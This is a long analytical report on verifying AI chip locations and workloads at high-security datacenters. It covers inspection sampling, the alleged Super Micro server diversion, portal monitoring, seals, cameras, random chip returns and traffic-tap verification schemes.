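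Inspectors should also search any Black Zone in the same building, because it could contain undeclared chips or the far end of a hidden cable. A valid reply shows that the chip is in the Red Zone if they search only that zone's boundary, or somewhere in the building if they search the outer walls instead.

Someone must watch the exits throughout the visit because, as Baker warns, an operator could move undeclared chips into rooms that the inspectors have already searched or don't plan to enter. He suggests counting the chips in server rooms, checking the identifiers of selected ones, and looking for chips in areas where the operator has declared none. Only this part of the visit tests whether the facility holds undeclared chips, since every later step starts from the operator's list.

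Even a thorough search covers only one site. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because of its early focus on inspecting facilities.

### How many chips to check

Once the list is fixed and the doors are being watched, the inspectors choose which chips to examine. They should choose on the spot, using a random method the operator can't predict, such as dice.

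Suppose the operator declares *N* chips, *M* of them are missing, and the inspectors check *n*. The chance that they pick only chips that are present is

C(*N* − *M*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspectors need enough checks to bring this below 5%. At a site with 20,000 declared chips, they would need the following numbers:

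| Chips missing | Share of the site | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 200 | 1% | 296 |
| 20 | 0.1% | About 2,780 |
| 1 | 0.005% | 19,000 |

Baker uses a simpler formula, log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*), where *p* is the desired chance of detection. It assumes inspectors may pick the same chip twice, so it gives slightly larger samples, 299 chips if 200 are missing and 2,995 if 20 are missing.

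The number of checks depends mainly on the share of chips missing. A site with 100,000 chips and 1,000 missing would also need about 300 checks. The verifier therefore has to decide how small a theft it wants to catch. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, 200 chips would be worth $6 million and 20 chips $600,000, so a smuggler might find either theft worthwhile.

Repeated visits make small thefts easier to detect. If 20 chips are missing, one round of 296 checks has about a 26% chance of detecting at least one of them. Four visits, each with a new random sample, would raise the chance to about 70% if 20 chips were still missing at every visit.

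These figures assume that:

- the operator fixed the list before the draw;
- every chip on the list was equally likely to be chosen;
- nobody moved chips between checks;
- a missing chip always fails its check.

If 200 or more chips were missing, the inspectors would probably find out from the 296 checks, but passing all of them doesn't prove that every chip is present.

#### Testing whole servers

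Many AI servers hold eight GPUs, so 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 servers. A random sample of 296 chips would be spread over about 281 of them. Once a technician has disconnected a server, challenging all eight GPUs takes little longer than challenging one, so the inspectors might as well choose 281 servers at random and challenge every GPU in them.

By checking 281 random servers, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is missing, even if the operator removed the 200 chips as 25 complete servers. If the operator took one chip from each of 200 servers, the inspectors would be almost certain to find a gap.

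### Serial numbers and dummy servers

Inspectors usually begin by checking the serial number on each chosen chip or server. In March 2026, US prosecutors described a scheme designed to defeat this check. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment of Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips.

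Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and that the conspirators sent them on to China. To hide this, the conspirators allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas in the warehouse where the real servers were supposed to be (Fortune, 2026). Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another person removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the replicas, which they then repackaged.

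*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) says that the employees and associates were preparing for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly attended the inspection posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

Sun has pleaded guilty in what prosecutors call a $2.5 billion scheme, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea doesn't prove the charges against the others.

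If the allegations are true, the numbers the inspectors checked were correct but belonged to other machines. Avellar and Grunewald recommend examining labels for signs of tampering and physically probing equipment to confirm that it works. If 200 of the 20,000 chips were replicas, 296 checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing the fraud if every check recognized a replica, but only about a 26% chance if a visual check spotted one only one time in ten.

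The alleged replicas were boxed in a warehouse, where an inspector might not expect to switch anything on. In a working datacenter, the chosen chip should be running or the operator should be able to start it. Spare chips in storage also need to be switched on, even if a technician has to install them in a server first.

### Challenging a chip in front of the inspector

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and using cryptographic attestation of a powered-on chip as confirmation. They note that attestation takes more time and resources. At an SL5 site, the test of one server might go as follows:

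1. A technician moves any work off the server and clears its memory.
2. The technician unplugs its network cables while the inspector checks that nothing else is connected.
3. The inspector connects an approved instrument by cable and sends a fresh nonce.
4. Each GPU signs the nonce, and the instrument checks the signatures and the chips' identities against the declared list.
5. The technician reloads the server's software and reconnects it.

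The operator can use its own tested and signed software to pass the nonce to the GPUs, which avoids bringing the verifier's code into a Weight Enclave. The inspector doesn't have to trust the operator's software, because the software can't forge a signature without the chip's key.

Some newer systems connect 72 GPUs across a whole rack. If the GPUs can't work separately, the technician would have to isolate the rack instead of a single server, and more work would stop during each test.

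#### The inspector's instrument

The operator may suspect that the instrument contains spying equipment, and the inspectors may suspect that the operator has altered it. The instrument should have no radio, camera or microphone, which would satisfy the Red Zone rules, and no more memory than the test requires.

The inspectors could bring ten identical instruments and let the operator choose one at random for the test. The operator would take the other nine apart. If all ten contained the same hidden device, a competent search of the nine should find it. If only one did, the operator would have a one-in-ten chance of choosing it for the test. The inspectors would keep the chosen instrument in sight until they had finished.

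After an inspection, the operator would probably want to destroy the device the inspectors used to check the chips' signatures, so that it couldn't carry secrets out. The inspectors then couldn't take it home to look for signs of tampering, but they could test it on site before handing it over, perhaps by giving it signatures they already knew to be good or bad.

If the inspectors were checking only a few chips, they could do without an instrument. A technician could type in the 64-character nonce and print out the signature for the inspectors to check elsewhere. This would be slow and delay the result, but nothing electronic would have to enter the building.

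### Failed checks and the final report

A chip may be missing or changed because staff replaced it, not because someone stole it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, which found that staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At the same rate, a site with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year. If the operator's list were six months out of date, about 45 entries would be wrong, and a random sample of 296 would have an almost even chance of including at least one wrong entry.

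Inspectors should ask for both the repair record and the failed chip. An SL5 operator may want to destroy failed chips in case they still hold protected data. Baker suggests having inspectors present when a facility destroys chips, which would stop an operator from selling a working chip and recording it as scrap. If that would require too many visits, the operator could store failed chips until the inspectors' next visit.

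A chip that won't start is harder to judge. Seeing an object with the right serial number doesn't prove that the chip is genuine, since the inspectors in the Super Micro case could see that too. Inspectors should record the chip as unverified until someone repairs it or shows by another method that it is genuine.

Avellar and Grunewald's procedure ends with a report that lists the chips verified, any discrepancies, and the company's explanations or proposed corrections. They also want inspectors to take photographs stamped with the time and location, but the SL5 draft doesn't allow cameras in Red Zones. The inspectors and the operator could instead sign a written record of each check, noting any room or rack that the operator refused to show. They would need to agree before the visit on what the report may contain, because an inspector who learns of the restrictions only on the way out may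 have to leave the evidence behind.

### The cost of a visit

At 15 minutes per server, one team would need about 70 hours to test 281 servers, so two teams could finish in roughly a working week. Searching the building would take more time. These times are illustrative, since nobody appears to have published a trial.

Interrupting the chips' work may cost more than paying the inspectors. For a rough estimate of inspection costs, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, 296 checks would take up 29,600 chip-days, equivalent to stopping a 20,000-chip site for about a day and a half. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the lost computing time would be worth about $1.4 million. Making 2,780 checks would be equivalent to stopping the site for almost 14 days.

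The actual interruption could be much smaller if only one server stopped at a time. It could also be larger, because a training run may use thousands of chips together and stop when one server drops out. An operator could save the run's progress and test the servers during planned maintenance, but then the inspection would no longer be a surprise.

Operators of nuclear facilities already accept considerable disruption from inspections. Baker cites an IAEA account that verifying a large facility's inventory may take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks. He estimates that, as a share of the world economy, the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be lower than those of nuclear safeguards or, if higher, less than ten times higher. That estimate is for ordinary datacenters, so it leaves out the costs of clearances, SL5 escorts and dismantled instruments.

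The US export agency, BIS, may be limited more by its shortage of staff and money than by the cost of any one visit. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. They do not expect the administration's request of $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027 to close the gap completely. BIS could use timing checks to decide which connected sites to visit. Without those checks, an SL5 site abroad would need regular visits whether or not anything looked suspicious. There would probably be few such sites, so BIS or accredited auditors might still manage the visits.

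### How inspection compares with remote checks

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking where chips are. The last column of this table applies the SL5 draft's rules to each method and is not part of their work.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | At an SL5 site |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Possible with escorts and approved equipment |
| Timing replies from landmark servers | High | Not invasive | Outside landmarks can't reach the chips |
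| Requests to send in randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Possible if the operator will release used chips |
| Remote inspection through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only | Conflicts with the camera ban and the air gap |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Conflicts with the camera ban and the air gap |
| Export document checks | Low | Not invasive | Possible |

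Avellar and Grunewald rate a method "high" if it is difficult to evade for all the opponents they consider, from brokers and shell companies to well-resourced groups linked to a state. The ratings are their judgments, and no experiment supports them. The rating for timing seems generous, because they also describe how an operator could use fast private links or take over landmarks. The Super Micro allegations raise similar doubts about inspections that rely on looking at labels.

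Video gets a lower rating mainly because an operator could stage the scene or substitute AI-generated footage. At connected sites, Avellar and Grunewald favour using timing continuously, video periodically, and visits for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. An SL5 site would lose timing and video, the two cheaper checks, so verification there would rely much more on visits by inspectors.

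Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also see a strong case for inspections. They rate counting chips and checking their identifiers as highly feasible in less than a year, and estimate that secure location features built into chips would take at least two years. They assume a state opponent that might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They think the main difficulty with inspections is persuading governments to let the inspectors in. Thiergart also co-wrote the SL5 draft.

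### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, is a precedent for admitting inspectors to sensitive places. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The host can't simply refuse, but it can negotiate what the inspectors see, an arrangement known as managed access.

Under Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the site makes. The host may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to certain areas. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in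 another way that the hidden area is not connected with the suspected violation.

Most of this would work well at an SL5 site. The operator could cover screens and labels, let the inspectors choose servers at random, and admit only one inspector to a Weight Enclave. An instrument that showed only whether each signature was valid would work much like a test that reports only whether a banned chemical is present.

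The treaty's timetable would suit chip inspections less well. The host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. To stop the host from removing evidence in the meantime, the treaty provides for monitoring vehicles that leave. That suits a search for banned chemicals and would help catch an operator removing undeclared chips. But an operator with missing chips would want to bring them back, so inspectors would also have to monitor arriving vehicles.

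Challenge inspections are also largely untested, because no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Nobody has shown that a state would accept one at its most secret site, or that inspectors could reach a firm conclusion with much of the equipment covered. An SL5 operator could reasonably cover a screen, but covering a cable or the back of a server could hide the link the inspectors were looking for.

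## Keeping the result valid between visits

Even a thorough inspection shows only which chips were in the building that day. To learn whether any chips leave before the next visit, the verifier of an SL5 site needs methods that work without a network, such as guards at the doors, seals, cameras or surprise requests to see a particular chip.

No one appears to have published a trial of these methods at an SL5 site, so we can only infer how well they fit the SL5 draft's rules. Figures without a named source are illustrative.

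### Portal monitoring at missile plants

Portal monitoring means checking everything that enters or leaves a site at a few fixed exits. Once inspectors have counted the chips inside, monitors at the doors can keep the count up to date without going in. If *N*(*t*₀) is the number of chips at the inspection, the number at a later time *t*₁ is

*N*(*t*₁) = *N*(*t*₀) + chips brought in − chips taken out.

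The United States and the Soviet Union used this method under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 1988, 24 American inspectors arrived at a missile plant in Votkinsk, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the inspectors could watch the exits day and night for up to 13 years and patrol the perimeter, but couldn't enter the plant.

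The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) says the limit was 30 inspectors for each side and that INF monitoring ended on 31 May 2001. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, in The Moscow Times, reports that the American mission at Votkinsk continued under START, a treaty on long-range missiles. Baker counts three monitored plants.

The monitors focused on objects large enough to hold a banned missile. Baker explains that these could leave only through designated exits and with advance notice from the plant. A fence with sensors, or cameras with lights and motion detectors, covered the rest of the perimeter. The rules also banned open underground passages. The monitors had their own power supply.

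At the exits, monitors could look at an object, measure it and weigh it. Monitors at Votkinsk had a harder task because they had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The treaty therefore let the Americans X-ray departing railcars with a machine called CargoScan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets raised concerns about the machine, and the Americans changed some technical and operating details before it went into use. An SL5 operator might well object to an X-ray machine at its exits. The Votkinsk dispute suggests that the two sides should agree on the machine's design before monitoring begins.

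### Why an SL5 site suits portal monitoring

Scher and Thiergart rate portal monitoring of AI datacenters as highly feasible in less than two years. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them jointly. Their estimate is rough and seems optimistic about how easy the search would be. Unlike a missile, which needs a railcar or a large truck, a GPU fits in a rucksack, so monitors would have to search people and bags as well as vehicles.

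SL5 rules make that search easier. The Red Zone's mantraps make people pass through one at a time, and guards must respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how the operator stores protected material. Staff can't carry phones or other wireless devices, so they would have to explain any electronic device in a bag. The NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on also includes a control, PE-16, under which operators authorise and record equipment entering or leaving. Monitors could compare that record with what they see.

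The operator has its own reasons to search people as they leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking staff at exits for data storage devices. The operator's guard and the verifier's monitor could share an X-ray machine just outside the mantrap, beyond the Red Zone, with the guard looking for stolen drives and the monitor looking for stolen chips.

Some drives would leave legitimately, because the SL5 draft requires encrypted physical media for transfers that exceed a Weight Enclave's data cap. The monitor would need to confirm that a case contained drives and no accelerators, but wouldn't need to read the drives.

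Suppose the site has one door for staff and one for equipment, with two monitors at each around the clock. That comes to 4 × 168 = 672 hours a week, or 17 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. The INF limit of 30 people would be enough.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the INF monitors as a precedent for watching datacenters because they could weigh and scan vehicles without entering the plant. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a more intrusive arrangement in which inspectors are always at the facility. An SL5 operator would probably prefer monitors who stay outside, since they wouldn't need escorts or see the equipment.

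The INF monitors mainly checked what left the site. At a datacenter, monitors should check deliveries as carefully as departures, because the operator could bring in undeclared chips or return missing ones shortly before an inspection. If the SL5 Network covers several buildings, each building needs its own monitors. When chips move between buildings, monitors at the first could seal the crate and monitors at the second could check the seal.

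If each search has a 90% chance of finding a hidden chip, a thief who takes one chip has a 10% chance of getting it out. A thief who takes five chips on five different days has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting them all out. This assumes the searches are independent, but an insider who finds a blind spot, such as a waste container that nobody opens, could use it every time.

### Seals on racks and servers

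A tamper-evident seal is a tag, wire or film that is hard to remove and replace without leaving a mark. The IAEA uses seals and cameras so that inspectors need to re-measure stored nuclear material less often. If the seals and cameras indicate that nobody has opened a container, the agency can rely on its earlier count. Baker reports that the agency verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020.

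An intact seal on a server rack would be evidence that nobody had opened the rack since the last visit, but not that the rack had stayed in the building. The operator could move the whole rack to another country, run it there for ten months and bring it back with the seal unbroken. Inspectors could make this harder by looping the seal's wire through an anchor in the concrete floor.

Portal monitors would help too, because a thief who wanted to keep the seal intact would have to take the whole rack, which is far too large to hide in a bag.

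A simple seal has no radio, camera or microphone, so SL5's ban on such devices doesn't apply to it. A seal that sent a radio alarm when someone broke it would violate the ban. A wired alarm might be acceptable, but running another cable into a Weight Enclave rack could weaken the rack's shielding. Without an alarm, the verifier learns of a broken seal only when someone next inspects it.

#### How seals fail

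An operator could replace a broken seal with a copy. The IAEA makes this harder by giving its seals unique features that are difficult to counterfeit. Inspectors at an SL5 site could photograph those features before bringing a seal into the Red Zone. They couldn't bring a camera in on the next visit, so to compare the seal closely with the photographs, they would have to cut it off, take it outside and fit a new one.

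An operator could also bypass the seal, for example by unscrewing the back of the rack, so inspectors should examine the hinges, panels and screws as well as the seal.

A broken seal doesn't prove theft, because a technician may have broken it during a repair. Scher and Thiergart note that tamper-evident measures help detect violations but don't prevent tampering on their own, and need enforcement. Without consequences for unexplained broken seals, the operator could break as many as it liked.

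#### The burden of repairs

At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 20,000 GPUs would replace about 90 a year. That rate is uncertain because it is based on fewer than five replacements a year in a single fleet. A site that uses its chips more heavily might replace many more.

Technicians also open racks to repair fans, power supplies and cables. At a site with 2,500 servers in 625 racks, they would open a rack about seven times a day if each server needed one repair a year. If the repairs happened at random, only about 37% of the racks would still have their original seals after three months.

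Seals closer to the chips would last longer. Where a server's GPUs sit in their own tray, a seal across the edge of the tray could stay intact while a technician replaced a fan elsewhere in the server. If only GPU replacements broke these seals, about 22 of the 2,500 would break in three months, leaving 99% intact.

After replacing a GPU, the technician could fit a numbered spare seal and record the repair. At the next visit, inspectors would test every server that had a new seal. At 15 minutes per server, 22 servers would take five and a half hours.

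### Cameras and live video

Nuclear inspectors often leave cameras in place between visits. Avellar and Grunewald describe the IAEA's Next-Generation Surveillance System, which keeps its cameras in tamper-indicating containers. A United Nations commission installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq to confirm that no banned activity was taking place.

Nuclear inspectors can also combine cameras with laser scanners, which detect anything that crosses a virtual boundary around the guarded items. Someone trying to hide a removal would have to deceive the cameras and the scanners at the same time.

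Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors install their own cameras facing the chips to check that nobody adds, removes or alters any. Where fixed cameras aren't practical, Avellar and Grunewald suggest live walkthroughs. A member of the operator's staff carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor tells them, for example, to open a certain rack or hold up a code.

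#### The risk of synthetic video

AI software could replace a live video feed with a synthetic one that falsely shows a compliant datacenter. Avellar and Grunewald recommend unpredictable requests, encrypted video that the auditor controls, and cameras that watch each other. They also recommend giving each camera a cryptographic key to show which device recorded the footage.

Like an AI chip's key, the camera's key identifies the device but not its surroundings. An operator could point a genuine camera at a screen, or move it to a replica room, and its signature would still be valid. An unexpected request makes a recording useless, but might not defeat software that can generate a suitable response in real time.

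Suitable cameras may also be hard to buy. Avellar and Grunewald say that IAEA-grade cameras aren't commercially available. They found a commercial model with digital certificates and a security chip, but couldn't confirm that it adds the time and location to its footage.

#### Cameras outside the Red Zone

The SL5 draft rules out fixed cameras and walkthroughs inside a Red Zone. It doesn't mention laser scanners, so a wired scanner without a camera might be allowed. The operator could still refuse it, since its map of the room could reveal the equipment layout.

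Cameras outside the Red Zone are more promising. They could watch the outer door of each mantrap, the loading dock and the building's exterior walls. They could also send live video over the internet, because a Black Zone has no network path to protected information. The mantrap's interlocking doors would stop a camera outside from seeing into the Red Zone.

The operator would want to examine each camera first, in case it contained a receiver for the faint signals that computers give off. The Red Zone's shielding would reduce that risk. The verifier would want to install the cameras itself and check them for tampering on each visit.

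An outside camera could record a rack leaving on a trolley but not a GPU hidden under someone's coat, so it would detect large removals better than small ones. The verifier could compare the footage with the operator's equipment log. If the log listed three loads on a day when the camera recorded four, the verifier could ask the operator about the unlisted load or send inspectors.

### Random return requests

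Avellar and Grunewald propose another check that needs neither a network nor a visit. BIS, the US export agency, would choose a chip at random from a registry and tell its owner to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within, for example, 24 to 48 hours. BIS could require the owner to use an established shipping company, which would make it harder to send the chip from an unauthorised place. If the chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or didn't arrive, BIS would investigate. Otherwise, it would check the chip's identity and send it back.

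A signed reply can travel around the world in a fraction of a second, but a chip has to go by road or air. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the short deadline helps confirm that the chip was already in the country. It doesn't prove this, because someone could fly a missing chip back from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours and still deliver it on time.

The method is more convincing against a smuggler who has already sold the chip than against a company or state that has moved its own chips to a secret site. The smuggler's buyer would have to stop a server, remove one particular GPU and trust the smuggler to return it. The company or state would have much less trouble bringing a chip back.

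Avellar and Grunewald warn that embassy staff would need training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. An office with its own test server could also have the chip sign a nonce.

If 10% of a site's chips were missing all year, two requests a month, or 24 in total, would have a 92% chance of naming at least one missing chip. If 1% were missing, the chance would be only 21%.

Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to add only a small fraction to the number of chips datacenters already replace. At this site, 24 requests would add about 27% to the 90 annual replacements, but that is still fewer than one extra removal every two weeks.

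#### Releasing a chip that has handled protected weights

An SL5 operator worries less about disruption than about letting the chip leave. A GPU's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but the GPU's circuit board also has permanent storage for firmware. If an insider hid data there, 16 megabytes could hold 500,000 256-bit encryption keys or a large amount of secret code, but not a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes.

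A foreign laboratory could also try to extract the chip's own keys while it had the chip. The operator could erase temporary keys before shipping the chip, but the permanent identity key would have to stay for the embassy's signature test.

The first SL5 draft adds no guidance on clearing hardware for release. The NIST catalogue has a general control for erasing storage media, MP-6, but the operator would have to decide whether any erasure was good enough to stop a state laboratory from recovering data. A cautious operator might refuse to release any accelerator from a Weight Enclave. If the verifier agreed to request only chips from elsewhere on the SL5 Network, it would have no return check on the chips that run the most valuable models.

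The returned chip would also be a risk, because someone at the embassy could have tampered with it. It would need the tampering inspection that Thiergart and colleagues require for critical hardware. NIST says this inspection applies to components removed from areas the organisation controls. The operator might prefer to discard returned chips, which would cost $720,000 a year for 24 chips at $30,000 each. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could lend replacements while it checks the originals, but an SL5 operator would have to inspect the loaned chips too.

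A shorter journey would avoid most of these problems. The verifier could name a chip and give the operator one hour to bring it to a test room beside the Red Zone, where the portal monitors would watch it sign a nonce. The operator's staff could guard the chip throughout and then return it to its server. Meeting a one-hour deadline would also be much better evidence of the chip's location than meeting a 48-hour one, because the operator would have little time to fetch a chip from another city.

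### A year at one site

A hypothetical site has 20,000 GPUs in 2,500 servers, with one door for staff and one for equipment. The verifier makes one unannounced visit each quarter, on a random date. The operator can't plan around the next visit, as it could if it knew that visits came about 91 days apart. However, two visits might be almost six months apart if one fell at the start of a quarter and the next at the end of the following quarter.

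| Activity | Amount in one year |
|---|---|
| Inspection visits | 4, each testing 281 random servers and all servers with replaced GPUs |
| Searches of people leaving | About 110,000, if 100 people a day each leave three times |
| Equipment loads checked, in either direction | About 520, at ten a week |
| GPUs replaced | About 90 |
| Requests to bring a named chip to the test room | 24 |

The operator keeps each failed GPU until the inspectors have seen it. If two visits were six months apart, the operator would need to store about 45 failed GPUs.

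The next table gives the longest time a removal could go unnoticed. It leaves out the 24 requests because they would only sometimes expose a missing chip sooner. It assumes that inspectors check every tray seal on every visit and that the operator can't copy or bypass a seal. At one minute per seal, checking all 2,500 would take about 42 hours, or roughly half a working week for two teams.

| Checks in use | One GPU removed for good | 200 GPUs removed for good | GPUs returned before the next visit |
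|---|---|---|---|
| Visits only | Probably years | Almost six months, with about a 95% chance of detection at the next visit | Never noticed |
| Visits and seals | Almost six months | Almost six months | Almost six months |
| Visits, seals and searches at the doors | Almost six months if the search fails | Almost six months if every search fails | Almost six months if every search fails |
| The same, with monitors checking every seal every four weeks | About four weeks if the search fails | About four weeks if every search fails | About four weeks if every search fails |

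With visits alone, a single missing GPU is very hard to detect. Each visit tests about 11% of the servers, so the inspectors would need 26 visits, or six and a half years, for a 95% chance of testing the server with the missing GPU. Random visit dates give some protection against temporary removals, since a 30-day absence has about a one-in-three chance of overlapping a visit.

Searches at the doors would catch most thefts immediately, but if a GPU got past the search, nobody would notice until someone checked its seal. To shorten that delay, someone would have to go inside to check seals more often. The portal monitors already work at the site, so they could check 625 seals a week under escort, which would take about ten hours. The operator would then have to let them into the Red Zone. The INF Treaty's equivalent arrangement never required missile plants to give monitors that kind of access.

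A delay of almost six months might satisfy a government that licensed the export, but a rival state would probably want at least the seal checks every four weeks. The facility's owner wants to know within hours, but it can have every chip sign a fresh nonce over the internal network each hour and send staff to find any that don't answer.

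## Combining location checks with checks on what the chips compute

A verifier can know that all 20,000 declared chips are in building A without knowing what the chips are doing. They could be running an approved model or training one that an agreement forbids. Workload verification means checking what the chips compute.

Checking what the chips compute depends on location checks, because the verifier has to know how much computing the operator must account for. Over 90 days, 20,000 chips provide 20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can account for 42 million, the other 1.2 million are equivalent to about 556 chips working full time on something unknown. If the building also held 500 undeclared chips, the gap would be nearly twice as large without the verifier knowing.

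Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend locating the chips first, setting aside facilities that couldn't support a large training run, and then checking the rest for unexplained chip-hours. They warned in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. The descriptions of how these methods would work at an SL5 site are mostly inferred from the SL5 draft's rules, and figures without a named source are illustrative.

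### Four claims and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four co-authors, divides the verifier's task into four claims:

- the operator has described its declared jobs accurately;
- those jobs obey the agreed rules;
- the declared chips are doing no other large-scale work;
- no large group of undeclared chips exists anywhere else.

A cheating state needs only one gap in verification, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detecting a violation of the claim that is hardest to verify. If a verifier had a 95% chance of detecting a violation of any of the first three claims but only a 30% chance of detecting undeclared chips, which would violate the fourth, a state that wanted to cheat would do best to use undeclared chips.

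The paper then proposes six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, check all four claims without the other layers. Three layers are technical: security features built into the chips, network taps that copy the data passing between machines, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

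Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, and nothing has to cross the air gap. According to the paper, OpenAI publicly credited 287 people for its GPT-4 model, any of whom might have reported a violation. Reporting would be difficult at an SL5 site because SenL-5 staff are monitored and under lasting restrictions. An agreement would have to exempt reports to the verifier from both, perhaps only on a short list of permitted subjects.

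### Recording traffic without taking it off the site

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, proposes a system for two rival states that don't trust each other's electronics. The system is still at the design stage, and Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

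The operator would arrange its chips in groups, so that all traffic in or out of a group passes through a tapped link. For running finished models, a group could be as small as a few hundred chips. Recording would work as follows:

1. A request enters the group and the model's answer comes out. The tap copies everything on the link without interpreting it.
2. The tap calculates a hash of each batch of traffic and signs it. The operator can't later produce different traffic with the same hash, so the hash commits it to the record.
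3. The signed hashes leave the building by optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the operator an identical copy.
4. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the tap has not hidden any secrets in them.
5. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.

The traffic never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The tap has fixed circuits and ideally no software, so an attacker has very little to exploit.

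Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It should also work with existing chips and take weeks or months to install.

### Examining a sample in an evaluation room

Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random and asks for the traffic they were computed from to be examined in an air-gapped evaluation room inside the operator's datacenter. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, and the operator, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one. The room might need only three racks.

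The operator feeds the stored traffic to all three clusters. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, then reruns the job to see whether the declared model produces the recorded answer. It also checks whether the model was approved and whether anyone used it for a banned purpose. The clusters compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree.

If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the operator may have lied about the job or there may be a technical fault. They also investigate if the clusters disagree. The verifier's cluster could disagree on purpose to leak one bit of secret information, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

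A rerun can give a slightly different answer from the original because AI chips round their results, which makes the answer depend on the order in which numbers are added. The operator therefore records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. According to Cankaya, another computer can use this information to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly.

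The clusters also need fast chips that neither state can fully trust. Each side would pair its fast chips with a simple computer of its own. The simple computer gives the fast chip the job's inputs but not the answer the operator claimed. A sabotaged chip then can't fake a match, because it doesn't have the answer it would need to copy.

The verifier samples records as it samples chips during an inspection. If it checks 3,000 records at random and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of all the records are false.

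The system can deter cheating without making it impossible. Cankaya assumes that a state in an agreement wants to keep any cheating secret. Such a state is deterred if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, is greater than the expected gain from cheating.

Training is harder to monitor than running finished models. Chips exchange far more data during training, so the operator would need much larger groups or taps on extremely fast internal links. Engineers are still studying whether simple optical splitters can work on those links.

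### Why rivals struggled to trust the same electronics

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. The radiation from a warhead can help show that it is genuine, but detailed measurements could also reveal secrets about its design. An information barrier is a closed system that takes the measurements, analyses them and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

Cankaya describes two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform one specific operation on a compressed radiation measurement.

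When an inspector uses an electronic device to check a warhead, the host worries that the device will leak the measurements, and the inspector worries that it will pass a fake. Taking the device apart may not reassure either of them. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities that control how its transistors conduct. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya writes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than very simple chips.

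An evaluation room's task is much harder than an information barrier's, because it may involve rerunning a large AI model. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing for such reruns "a tall order". In Cankaya's solution, each state trusts only its own computers. The parts that both states must trust are optical splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures, which contain no digital logic and are much easier to inspect than computers.

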